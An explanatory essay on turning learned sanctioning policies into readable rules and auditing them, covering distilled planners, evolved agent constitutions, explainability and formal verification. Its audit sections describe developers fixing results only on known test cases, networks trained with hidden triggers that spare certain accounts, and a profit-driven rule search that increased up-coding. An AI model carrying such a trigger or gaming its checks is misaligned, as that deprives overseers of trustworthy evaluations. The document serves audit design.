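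A readable program can still surprise people who read it quickly. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) uses a language model to write Python programs for players in games where individual and group interests conflict, and then to revise them based on the group's results. A follow-up, *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), notes that all the players run the same code, but the code takes each player's identity number as an input and so can make them behave differently. A sanctioning program with this feature could apply the same code to everyone and still punish member 3 more harshly, though a careful reader could find the line responsible.

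### A planner on a network, in one formula

Oin and colleagues carried out the whole process for a planner that divides resources. In their game, 50 simulated players are connected in a network, with about four neighbours each. Each player is the centre of a pool shared with their neighbours, so a typical player belongs to about five pools. Cooperators contribute to all their pools and defectors to none. Each pool grows by half, up to a cap, and the planner divides the result among the pool's members. A player whose holdings fall below a minimum can't contribute.

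Equal division drove cooperation close to zero. Proportional division kept it at about 50 percent and produced a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. On networks where a few players have many connections and most have few, the trained planner raised cooperation to nearly 100 percent, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3.

The researchers first tested what the planner responds to in networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours. They set one input at a time to zero and measured how much the planner's allocations changed. Players' accumulated resources had the largest effect, larger than that of their most recent contributions. The researchers then gave the planner false figures for a player's resources while keeping everything else the same, and the allocations changed.

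They went on to approximate each allocation as a mixture of three simple principles. The share of a pool that goes to player *j* is

*w*<sub>equal</sub> × 1/*n* + *w*<sub>prop</sub> × *c*/*C* + *w*<sub>self</sub> × (1 if *j* is at the pool's centre, otherwise 0)

where *n* is the number of members, *c* is what *j* paid into this pool and *C* is what all members paid in. The three weights can't be negative and add up to 1.

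With the best weights for each of 40,000 recorded situations, the formula missed the planner's allocation by an average of only 0.00195 of the pool per person. But nobody can apply a rule whose weights are fitted after each decision, so this figure understates the error of a usable rule. To make a usable version, the researchers sorted the situations into 14 bands by the average resources of the pool's members and fixed the weights within each band. The average error rose to 0.00678, and it varied between bands, as four of them show.

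| Average resources of the pool's members | Equal | Proportional | Centre | Average error per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 17 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.070 |
| 17 to 24 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.008 |
| 24 to 53 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.003 |
| 432 to 440 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.003 |

Suppose four of a pool's five members pay in the same amount and the fifth, who isn't at the centre, pays nothing. The free rider still gets about 8 percent of the pool in the poorest band, but only 0.2 percent in the band from 24 to 53. So this rule is most lenient where people are poor, whereas Koster and colleagues' rule is strictest when the pool is low.

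The poorest band also has an error ten times the average, so it accounts for roughly half of the total error despite containing only about one situation in twenty. An error of 0.07 is about a third of an equal share in a group of five, and it affects players who are close to the minimum they need to contribute. This is another example of the fidelity trap, visible here because the study reported errors for each band.

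The weights in the rich bands are poor evidence of how the planner would treat a first free rider, though this weakness is less visible. When everyone contributes the same amount, equal and proportional division give identical shares, so the fit can hardly show which principle the planner is following.

This resource rule performed almost as well as the planner on networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours, but badly on networks where the number varies. The researchers so made a second version, whose weights also depend on how many connections the player at the pool's centre has. They fitted it to 50,000 situations from one such uneven network, with an average error of 0.0126.

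They then tested the rules on new networks, in games of 20,000 steps instead of the 200 used in training. The rule with connections kept cooperation high on all four types of network, while the planner's results got worse over time on two of them. Inequality under this rule was about what equal division would produce if everyone cooperated. Although the rule was copied from the planner, it outperformed it, probably because averaging the weights within bands removed some patterns that suited only the training networks.

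The better rule is also harder to read, since it has 46 bands with three weights each, but people can still check it and might object to what they find. When the player at the centre of a pool has only two neighbours and average resources are between 67 and 253, the rule gives that player 47 percent of the pool regardless of contributions. If the central player contributes nothing and the two neighbours contribute equally, the free rider gets 47 percent and each contributor gets 26 percent. The weights probably reflect games in which the central player was cooperating, but the rule doesn't require cooperation.

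Two larger reasons for caution are that the simulated players could change strategy only by copying a neighbour, and that training worked only when the planner began by imitating hand-made teacher rules. None of eight training runs succeeded without teachers, and none succeeded with equal and proportional division as teachers. When the researchers added a version of Koster and colleagues' pool-dependent rule, seven of eight runs succeeded. Although the planner stopped imitating its teachers halfway through training, the similarity between the distilled resource rule and that earlier rule is not independent evidence for either. The researchers had also chosen the three principles in advance, so the fit could not have identified a fourth.

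### Searching among readable rules from the start

Designers can also search for readable rules directly, without first learning an unreadable policy. They let a program propose rules, score each one in simulation, and keep and modify the best. *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (2026) does this for protocols that help groups innovate, with a language model proposing the changes over 200 rounds. Its program stores each protocol as Python code with a plain-language description. An institution using this method would have to check that the two match, because people will read the description but the computer will run the code.

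In *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) search for hospital rules and exclude neural networks because, they argue, auditors must be able to check such rules line by line. Their results give reason not to trust a rule just because it is readable. When the search aimed only for profit, it found readable rules that increased "up-coding", which means billing for patients as if they were sicker than they are. With a mixed objective, it found a program that eliminated up-coding and halved the number of rejected patients, while keeping most of the money that the profit-oriented rules brought in. Stopping up-coding through audits alone more than doubled the hospital teams' preference for easy patients. The teams in this simulation follow formulas, so real doctors might find other ways around a rule.

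A search can also produce rules written in ordinary sentences. In *MAC*, Thareja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) have language models learn rules for marking private information in documents. One model applies the current rules to labelled examples, others add, edit or remove a rule in response to the errors, and the system keeps a change if it improves the results. On legal documents, the learned rules scored 67.3 out of 100 on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 57.3 for the best existing tool tested. An institution might use the same method to learn rules from a clerk's past decisions.

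But Thareja and colleagues warn that language models can interpret a sentence inconsistently even when it seems clear to people. If a model applies a written rule, its interpretation is part of the rule people live under. Replacing the model could therefore change who gets sanctioned even if the wording stays the same.

### A good score under a harsh overseer

Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) evolved a whole set of rules in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*. Six AI agents, in two teams of three, gathered wood, stone and gems on a small grid for 40 turns and deposited them in team projects. Every ten turns, an "Overseer" eliminated the agent that had deposited the least. The agents could also attack or steal from one another. The researchers scored each society with

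0.5 × project completion + 0.3 × share of agents surviving − 0.2 × conflict

and never let the score fall below zero. Since the Overseer always eliminated four of the six agents, the highest possible score was 0.6.

| Rules the agents followed | Stability score | Project completion | Actions spent on communicating or sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three human-written principles: be helpful, harmless and honest | 0.249 | 30% | 62.2% |
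| Five rules written by Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.332 | 51% | 54.7% |
| Seven evolved rules | 0.556 | 91% | 0.9% |

In each of the search's 30 rounds, a language model received a set of rules and their results, then proposed an improvement. The winning rules require agents to deposit needed resources before doing anything else, and to broadcast a message only when they find a rich supply. Agents under the human-written principles often stopped to announce their plans while carrying wood they could have deposited.

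Neither comparison is quite fair. The human-written principles directed agents to gather and deposit resources, but did not specify when to deposit or which resources to collect first. They also stayed fixed, while the search could test and revise its rules for 30 rounds. Kumar and colleagues say that Claude knew the objective, but the prompt they print describes the game without giving the scoring formula. The results are also hard to reconcile with the published description. After eliminations, the agents have only 180 turns between them, and gathering one unit takes a turn. Even if they spent every turn gathering, they could collect at most 180 of the 300 units the projects need, too few for 91 percent completion. The simulation must have worked differently from its description, so the scores are more useful as a ranking than as measurements.

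The evolved rules are easy to read but not necessarily just. They govern how the agents behave, but the researchers wrote the punishment rule, and the search could not change it. The Overseer eliminates whoever comes last, even if everybody has worked hard. An agent can follow all seven evolved rules and still be eliminated. One of those rules requires agents to keep their deposits above those of the lowest teammate, which they can't all do.

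The score doesn't reveal this problem either. Two of six agents survived under each of the three sets of rules in the table, so survival added the same 0.1 to each score. Readers can see that the text gives agents instructions for avoiding elimination, but they have to look at the rest of the system to ask whether any agent should be eliminated.

### Explaining the network or replacing it

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues against letting the network make the decisions and using the distilled rule only to explain them. If the explanation matched the network completely, the network would be unnecessary. Otherwise, it will mislead some people, one in ten if it is right 90 percent of the time, and a person who receives it can't tell whether theirs is wrong.

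An explanation can also predict the decisions accurately but give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on it too. Rudin replies that COMPAS might use only factors correlated with race in the data, such as age and criminal record. A courier given such an explanation could spend an appeal attacking a reason the network never used.

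Rudin also argues that readable models don't have to be less accurate, at least when the inputs are meaningful quantities. A model with three rules, based on age and the number of past crimes, predicted new arrests as well as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 inputs. Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, about 73 percent of 130-entry forms will contain at least one error.

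Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) reply in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* that an explanation can help without reproducing how the system works. We rely on human experts' explanations even though these often don't match how the experts reached their judgements. They cite a study in which radiologists' accuracy in finding lung lesions rose by 4.7 percentage points when the system highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it. The radiologists also became better at overruling the system when it was wrong. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) adds that researchers can test and refine such explanations, as the sciences have learned to manage the biases of human experts.

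These replies are convincing for X-rays but don't apply well to punishment. Even a rough explanation can help a doctor find out whether a patient has a lesion, because the answer doesn't depend on what the software computes. But whether a courier broke a rule depends on what the rule is. If the explanation describes a different rule from the one the network applies, it misinforms the courier about what is punished.

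A doctor and a patient also usually want the same thing, while a platform and a courier it has suspended don't. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that several explanations can fit the same decision, so the provider can pick whichever suits its own interests without anyone noticing.

### Which version should govern

A network and a readable rule will sometimes produce different decisions, so the institution has to decide beforehand which one is binding. Suppose a platform's network suspends 500 couriers a year, and the published rule would have suspended 450 of them. If the network is binding, the other 50 lose work each year even though they complied with the only rule they could read. Making the rule binding would keep those 50 working and let anyone who is suspended check the decision against the text.

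That is the main reason to enact the readable rule and retire the network. The rule also stays the same until somebody openly changes it, and the people who adopt it can know what they are adopting. What the institution gives up is whatever the network did better, which depends heavily on the task. Ringer and Tokic compared networks with trees of up to 1,024 leaves before pruning them (higher scores are better):

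| Task | Network's score | Tree's score |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 500 | 488 |
| Driving a car up a hill | −101 | −102 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 149 | 233 |
| Making a two-legged robot walk | 3,917 | 1,815 |
| Making a robot cheetah run | 8,898 | 5,023 |

Trees lost about half of the score on the robot tasks, which require continuous control of several joints. Dividing a pool is much simpler and has only a few meaningful inputs, and Rudin expects little loss on problems of this kind. The evidence so far supports this. Koster and colleagues' readable rule earned as much as the planner in one experiment and slightly less in another, and Oin and colleagues' rule with connections did better than theirs.

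The downside of publishing the rule may be harder to measure. If players learn that sending back half is enough to avoid a sanction, some who used to send back 70 percent may drop to 50. Simulated players trained on people who had to guess the rule won't show this drop, so the designers need to test the rule on people who have read it. Keeping the network instead of publishing a rule wouldn't necessarily avoid the problem, because players who talk to one another can also work out a hidden threshold, which puts those who don't hear about it at a disadvantage.

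The institution could keep the retired network, run it on past cases without acting on the results, and list those where its output differs from the rule's. If the rule suspended ten couriers whom the network would have spared, and all ten had worked through a snowstorm, the managers could add an exception for bad weather. They could state their reason for the change, which would apply to everyone from a date they announce.

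A compromise would let the network waive sanctions but never impose one that the rule doesn't call for. This protects people from punishments they couldn't have foreseen. But if a courier serves a suspension while a colleague goes unpunished for the same conduct, the courier will want to know why, and nobody could explain the difference. It would be better to find the grounds for leniency and write them into the rule.

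AI agents can follow much longer rules than people can, so a tree with 769 nodes might be usable in a marketplace whose members are all software. But the firms that run the agents still need to know what they are agreeing to. A language model could summarise the tree for them, much as *Scheduling That Speaks* used ChatGPT to explain one of its programs. The summary can be wrong, but the firms could check it against the tree, which is the rule that decides their agents' cases.

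Sometimes no readable rule will closely match the network. If the sanction is a short delay, an institution might reasonably keep the network and publish firm limits on what it can do. If the sanction can cost people their income, the institution should enact the best rule it can explain and accept the lower performance, since it would otherwise be getting better performance by suspending people under a rule that nobody can show them.

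## Auditing a sanctioning rule before and during use

A readable rule can still be a bad one, and the organisation that wants to use it is poorly placed to notice. In an audit, someone outside that organisation compares the rule with a written standard and decides whether it passes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes such audits for the leading AI companies, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. Its advice on independence also applies to sanctioning rules. Auditors should disclose their financial ties, standard terms should stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and people who move between auditors and the companies they audit should wait out a cooling-off period.

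The standard has to be set before the audit and be specific enough to check. An auditor can check whether a platform's suspension policy ever takes more than three days' work from a courier without a person deciding it, but can only offer an opinion on whether the policy is "fair". The people who will live under the rule should help write the standard, because an operator that writes its own can leave out whatever its rule does badly.

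The auditor also needs the power to stop the rule. Under Brundage and colleagues' proposal, full reports go to a company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators. For a rule that can take away someone's income, it would be safer to agree beforehand that the rule can't take effect until it passes an audit, and that failing a later audit suspends it. Otherwise, an operator that has already paid for the training will be tempted to treat the findings as advice.

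### What the auditor gets to see

An auditor with "black-box" access can only feed cases to a system and look at the results. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, point out that the possible inputs are far too many to try, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. A developer who knows the test cases can also correct the results on those cases without fixing the underlying fault.

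Black-box access also hides how the parts of a system fit together. Suppose a network outputs a 40-round exclusion and a separate program shortens it to three rounds. The auditor sees only the three-round exclusion and passes the system. If a later update removes that program, the 40-round exclusions take effect.

"White-box" access lets the auditor inspect the network's internal numbers, which makes searching for failures much more efficient. Casper and colleagues also recommend "outside-the-box" access to code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results, which may be the most useful kind for auditing learned sanctions. The common-pool planner's objective fits in one sentence, and an auditor who read it could see that nothing in it protected a single player from exclusion. Finding this out by querying the network might take thousands of cases. The auditor could also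 learn from the training records whose behaviour the simulated players imitated and which games the researchers threw away.

Documents describe what the developers meant to build, though, so the auditor still has to run the system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least black-box access, because it provides evidence about the actual system. Even an auditor with both documents and black-box access depends partly on the operator's honesty. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. In January 2026 they considered the top two levels not yet feasible.

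### Tests of behaviour

The simplest test changes one fact and keeps the rest of the case the same. If a platform suspended a courier for declining twelve jobs, changing twelve to two should remove the suspension. Changing the courier's reason to ice should also remove it if the rule exempts unsafe jobs. But the auditor can only change facts the rule uses as inputs, so this test would never reveal that the common-pool planner couldn't tell a disconnected player from a free rider.

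To check that a smaller breach never draws a larger sanction, the auditor runs pairs of cases that differ only in the size of the breach. Comparing what people end up with is better than comparing the sanctions alone, because under the vote-seeking planner someone who gave a little could finish with less than someone who gave nothing. A rule that imposes the maximum on everyone would pass this test, so the test can't replace a cap. The test also can't compare breaches that nobody has ranked, such as declining ten jobs and losing one parcel.

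Changing an irrelevant trait, such as a courier's nationality, should not change the sanction, but somebody first has to decide which traits are irrelevant. One of the rules that Oin and colleagues distilled divides a pool differently depending on how many connections the player at its centre has. They argue that poorly connected players need protection from poverty traps, while highly connected ones would otherwise accumulate too much. If the standard counted connections as irrelevant, the rule would fail the audit for doing what its designers intended.

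Real people rarely differ in only one respect. The method in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) therefore compares people who differ in a sensitive trait and may also differ slightly in other ways. It works on models that add up the results of many decision trees, and counts only decisions that the model makes with enough confidence. It finds pairs of people who get different decisions and calculates upper and lower bounds on how common such cases are, which helps to distinguish an isolated case from a pattern. However, the bounds describe a share of all possible cases, including many that never occur.

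A rule can ignore a trait and still treat groups unequally. For example, a network with no information about where couriers live may suspend slow riders, most of whom live in hilly districts. The auditor should therefore compare how often the rule sanctions compliant people in each group. Suppose it suspends 90 of 9,000 compliant couriers from flat districts and 24 of 800 from hilly ones. The rates are 1 percent and 3 percent, but an auditor who checked only the overall rate of 1.2 percent would miss the difference.

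That comparison requires reliable data on who complied and which group they belong to. It can also miss errors that affect small groups. If a rule wrongly suspends 3 percent of hill couriers and the auditor has records for only 50 of them, the chance that those records contain no wrongful suspension is more than one in five.

To find the harshest sanctions, a program can start from an ordinary case, make a small change, keep the change if the sanction gets heavier, and repeat. This works better than testing random cases. The auditor should limit one such search to cases where people followed the rule, since any sanction it finds there is wrongful. The search can still stop at a harsh sanction and miss a harsher one.

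Real users will look for weaknesses as well, so the auditor should pay people to do it first. Some could earn a prize for taking as much as they can without a sanction, and others for getting an innocent player sanctioned. The second trick can do more harm, for example if rivals file false complaints against a courier, though operators may worry more about the first. Auditors should also use AI agents, which can try far more tricks than people can. But a short trial with a small prize won't show what people will attempt when their income depends on it.

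Finally, the operator can run the rule on live cases without acting on its output. This tests the rule on messy records that a simulator wouldn't produce. It can't show how people react to being sanctioned, because nobody loses anything. It can also hide the fact that a rule excludes people permanently. In the common-pool game, the proportional rule would shut an excluded player out for good if it were in force. During a silent run, though, that player would go on receiving offers and could start contributing again, so the rule would appear to let them back in.

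### How much a clean test record shows

Suppose an auditor runs 3,000 independent cases and finds no wrongful sanction. If the rule gets a share *p* of such cases wrong, the chance of 3,000 clean results is

(1 − *p*)<sup>3000</sup>

This chance is 5 percent when *p* is about 0.001. The auditor can therefore be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 0.1 percent. A rate of 0.1 percent would still mean 1,000 wrongful sanctions in a million decisions. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after *n* clean cases is 3/*n*.

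| Independent cases with no error | Error rate still possible at 95% confidence | Wrongful sanctions in a million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

A single error in 3,000 cases would raise the limit to about 0.16 percent. This calculation assumes that the cases are independent. If the 3,000 decisions concern 75 players over 40 rounds each, and each player behaves much the same throughout, they may be worth little more than 75 cases, which would leave an error rate of 4 percent possible. The cases must also resemble those the rule will be applied to in use. If the operator repairs a fault found in the test, the auditor needs new cases, because the operator has adjusted the rule to fit the old ones.

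Some failures are too rare to find with any realistic number of tests. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) examined six decision-tree policies for balancing a pole on a moving cart. All six had nearly perfect average scores, but one failed from 12 of 100 million random starting positions. A thousand test runs would have about a one in 8,000 chance of including such a start, and an auditor would need about 25 million runs to have a 95 percent chance. An error that rare in a sanctioning rule would hardly matter if it occurred at random, but it would matter if someone could trigger it on purpose or if the same person were in the triggering situation every week.

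### Proving that a limit holds

Formal verification can rule out such errors because it covers every situation within stated bounds, not just a sample. Suppose the standard forbids cutting off anyone who sent back at least 71 percent of their offer, but a leaf of the decision tree cuts off players who sent back less than 80 percent when the pool is below 150. The auditor gives both conditions to a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy them all. It returns a violation, such as a pool of 120 and a player who sent back 75 percent.

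If the leaf applied only to players who sent back less than 70 percent, no situation could satisfy both conditions. Once the solver has shown this for every leaf that cuts someone off, the auditor has a proof. The same method works for small programs made up of if-then rules and simple arithmetic.

That proof covers one decision at a time. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes it from proofs about sequences, in which each decision affects the next situation. Sequences matter for sanctions because a rule that cuts players off for one round at a time can still keep someone out for all 40 rounds.

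König and colleagues verify sequences of decisions made by decision trees. Their program starts with a box that contains every permitted starting situation. It cuts the box along the tree's questions so that the tree makes a single decision for each piece, calculates where each piece could end up, and repeats this for every step. To keep the calculation manageable, it may replace a result with a slightly larger box. If no box reaches a forbidden situation, the policy is safe. If one does, the violation may be real, or it may come from the space added when the box was enlarged.

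The program could not prove any of the six pole-balancing policies safe for the full 200 steps, and for one it got only as far as step 27. All six passed a check of the first 10 steps, as far as earlier proofs by Bastani and colleagues went. An auditor who verifies a sanctioning rule for only a few rounds could likewise miss a failure in later rounds.

Failed proofs can help designers repair a rule. König and colleagues retrained policies by starting them in the situations that led to violations. In a task where a car must climb out of a valley, 53 of 60 retrained policies provably reached the goal from every permitted start, compared with 46 of 60 after ordinary retraining. On the pole task, the average proof grew from 64 steps to at least 93, and most proof attempts ended because the computer ran out of memory.

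Proofs about sequences of decisions require an exact model of what happens after each decision. Designers know the arithmetic of a common pool exactly, but not how people will behave. The auditor can account for this by letting each simulated player send back any amount, from nothing to the whole offer, in every round. If a cap on exclusion is proved with all these responses allowed, it holds however people behave. The same method can't prove that contributions will stay high, because that depends on what people choose.

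### Why large networks are harder to verify

Many neural networks consist of units that either pass a number on or output zero. Ten such units have 1,024 possible on-off combinations, and a hundred have about 10<sup>30</sup>. The network does simple arithmetic within each combination, but a solver may have to work through a huge number of them before it can rule out a violation.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows that this difficulty affects two of the tests above. For networks of this kind, it is co-NP-complete to decide whether a larger input always gives at least as large an output, or whether a protected trait never changes the result. Roughly, an auditor who has found a violation can confirm it quickly, but no method can quickly settle every case unless P equals NP, which is an open question. Detecting a planted trigger is harder still.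 If a contractor has trained a network to spare any account with a certain pattern of payments, the auditor has to consider every possible pattern and, for each one, every case in which it could appear.

These results concern the worst case, and many real networks are easier to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest that shows the current state of the art. Thirteen programs worked on networks with between about 100 and 138 million adjustable numbers. Many tasks involved checking only whether small changes to one input, such as a photograph, could change the output, though some tested whether larger inputs gave larger outputs. While preparing one set of tasks, the organisers gave 60,000 questions about image networks to the program that later won the contest. It failed to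 settle 2,994 of them within 1,000 seconds each.

Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the thirteen programs gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the required counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and an early version of a new program gave 955. An auditor should therefore run more than one verifier and test any reported violation on the network itself.

A planner with nine inputs is small by these standards, so an auditor could probably verify limits on its individual decisions. The common-pool planner's memory makes this harder, because the auditor must also work out which memories a real game could produce. Marzari and colleagues list policies with memory as an open problem, along with systems of many agents, rare failures over long periods, and transformers, the design behind most language models. The vote-seeking planner had no memory, and designers who expect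 an audit have good reason to leave memory out too.

Designers can instead verify a decision tree fitted to the learned rule. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, fitted trees to networks that coordinate teams of drones. The trees matched 97.9 percent of the networks' decisions and met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five on safety. The trees and networks gave similar results in simulation, but this doesn't prove that the networks meet the same requirements. An institution can avoid this gap by using the tree itself as its rule, though the rule may still be too long for anyone to read, since each tree in the study had about 1,800 questions.

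Training can also build in a guarantee from the start, as *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) does for fairness. Anyone relying on such a guarantee should check what it covers. Some guarantees hold only for cases close to one particular person's, while others hold for everyone the rule could apply to and are much harder to establish.

### After the rule takes force

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers change the system and people change how they use it. They recommend that findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically if any of them stops holding.

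People need to know which rule is in force to tell whether an audit still applies. Each version should have a number, a starting date and a digest, which is a short code that a program calculates from the rule's file. Changing a single character of the rule gives a different digest, so anyone can check that the operator is using the version that passed the audit. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues published their ladder of sanctions in this form, and the program that applied it could impose only the sanctions listed in the file.

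The operator should also log every sanction with the version of the rule that produced it and the evidence behind it. If each entry includes a digest of the one before, nobody can alter an old entry without changing all the later ones. The operator could still rewrite the whole log, so it should send the latest digest to an outside party every day. These steps help expose tampering, but they don't show whether an entry was accurate when it was recorded.

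Appeals reveal only the mistakes that people complain about, so the auditor should also review a random sample of the sanctions that nobody appealed. Suppose there were 4,000 unappealed sanctions last year, and 12 of a sample of 200, or 6 percent, were wrongful. The true rate probably lies between 3.5 and 10 percent, which would mean between 140 and 400 wrongful sanctions. The auditor could also sample people the rule didn't sanction, to estimate how many free riders it misses.

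Once people know a threshold, many may contribute just above it, and the auditor's tests will then no longer reflect how they behave. The operator can watch for this by tracking how contributions cluster around each threshold and how many live cases fall outside the range the auditor tested.

An expiry date ensures that somebody reviews these changes. It also makes the operator justify keeping the rule, so the people under it don't have to campaign for repeal. Retraining should end the approval immediately, even if the expiry date hasn't passed.

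Some problems can't wait for the expiry date, so the operator and the auditor should agree in advance on what will suspend the rule. A single sanction above the cap or a single digest that doesn't match should suspend it. For ordinary mistakes, they could suspend the rule if a quarterly sample of 200 sanctions contains six or more wrongful ones. This would happen in about 2 percent of quarters if 1 percent of all sanctions are wrongful, and in 94 percent if 5 percent are. They also need a replacement ready, since a common pool can be depleted while they argue over a new rule.

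### An audit of a tool library

Suppose a tool library with 4,000 members wants fewer late returns. A trained system searches through readable rules in simulation for the one that keeps the most tools in use. It produces this:

1. A member who returns a tool late can't borrow for twice as many days as the tool was late, up to 28 days.
2. If the tool cost more than £400, the member can't borrow for 365 days.

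Software would apply the rule. A committee of members writes a standard with five requirements, hires an outside auditor, and agrees that the rule can't take effect unless it passes the audit. The auditor can see the rule, the simulation, and the library's records and software.

The auditor first replays 3,000 past loans, each from a different member. The rule suspends only members who were late, and for the right number of days, so the rate of wrongful suspensions appears to be below 0.1 percent. The auditor then runs the rule for eight weeks without enforcing its suspensions and again finds no problems.

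Then the auditor reads the rule. The standard says that no suspension may last more than 28 days unless a person decides it, and the second clause breaks this. The tests missed it because no tool on loan in that period cost more than £380. The library has since bought a cement mixer for £650, and the first member to return it a day late would have been suspended for a year.

The other defect appears when 40 volunteers follow the rule for a month. One of them returns a drill three days late and can't borrow for six days. She also has a saw due two days after she returns the drill. But the library's door opens only for members who are allowed to borrow, so she can't return the saw until it is four days late, and the rule suspends her for another eight days. Under the standard, a suspension is wrongful if the member could not have prevented the delay.

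Nobody could have found this problem by reading the rule, because the rule doesn't mention the door. The replay didn't reveal it because it treated each loan separately, and the silent run didn't reveal it because it locked nobody out. The auditor goes back to the records of the past year's 20,000 loans and finds that 210 would have fallen due while the borrower was locked out, and so would have led to a wrongful suspension.

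| Requirement | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No suspension over 28 days unless a person decides it | The second clause imposes 365 days | Fail |
| For the same tool, a shorter delay never brings a longer suspension | A solver checked every delay and price | Proved |
| Age, job and length of membership make no difference | The rule uses only the delay and the price | Pass |
| Fewer than 1 loan in 500 leads to a wrongful suspension | None in 3,000 separate loans, but about 1 in 95 with the locked door | Fail |
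| Night workers get no more wrongful suspensions than others | The records identify only 45 loans to night workers | Not settled |

The auditor fails the rule. The committee deletes the second clause, and the library installs a returns hatch outside the door. The auditor then replays the year's records member by member, with each member's loans together, and repeats the trial with new volunteers. The auditor finds no wrongful suspensions in either test.

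The second version is approved for twelve months on two conditions. The library must have the auditor review 50 unappealed suspensions each quarter, and it must collect enough data on night workers to settle the last requirement within six months. Any change to the door software suspends the approval until the auditor has tested the rule and the software together again.
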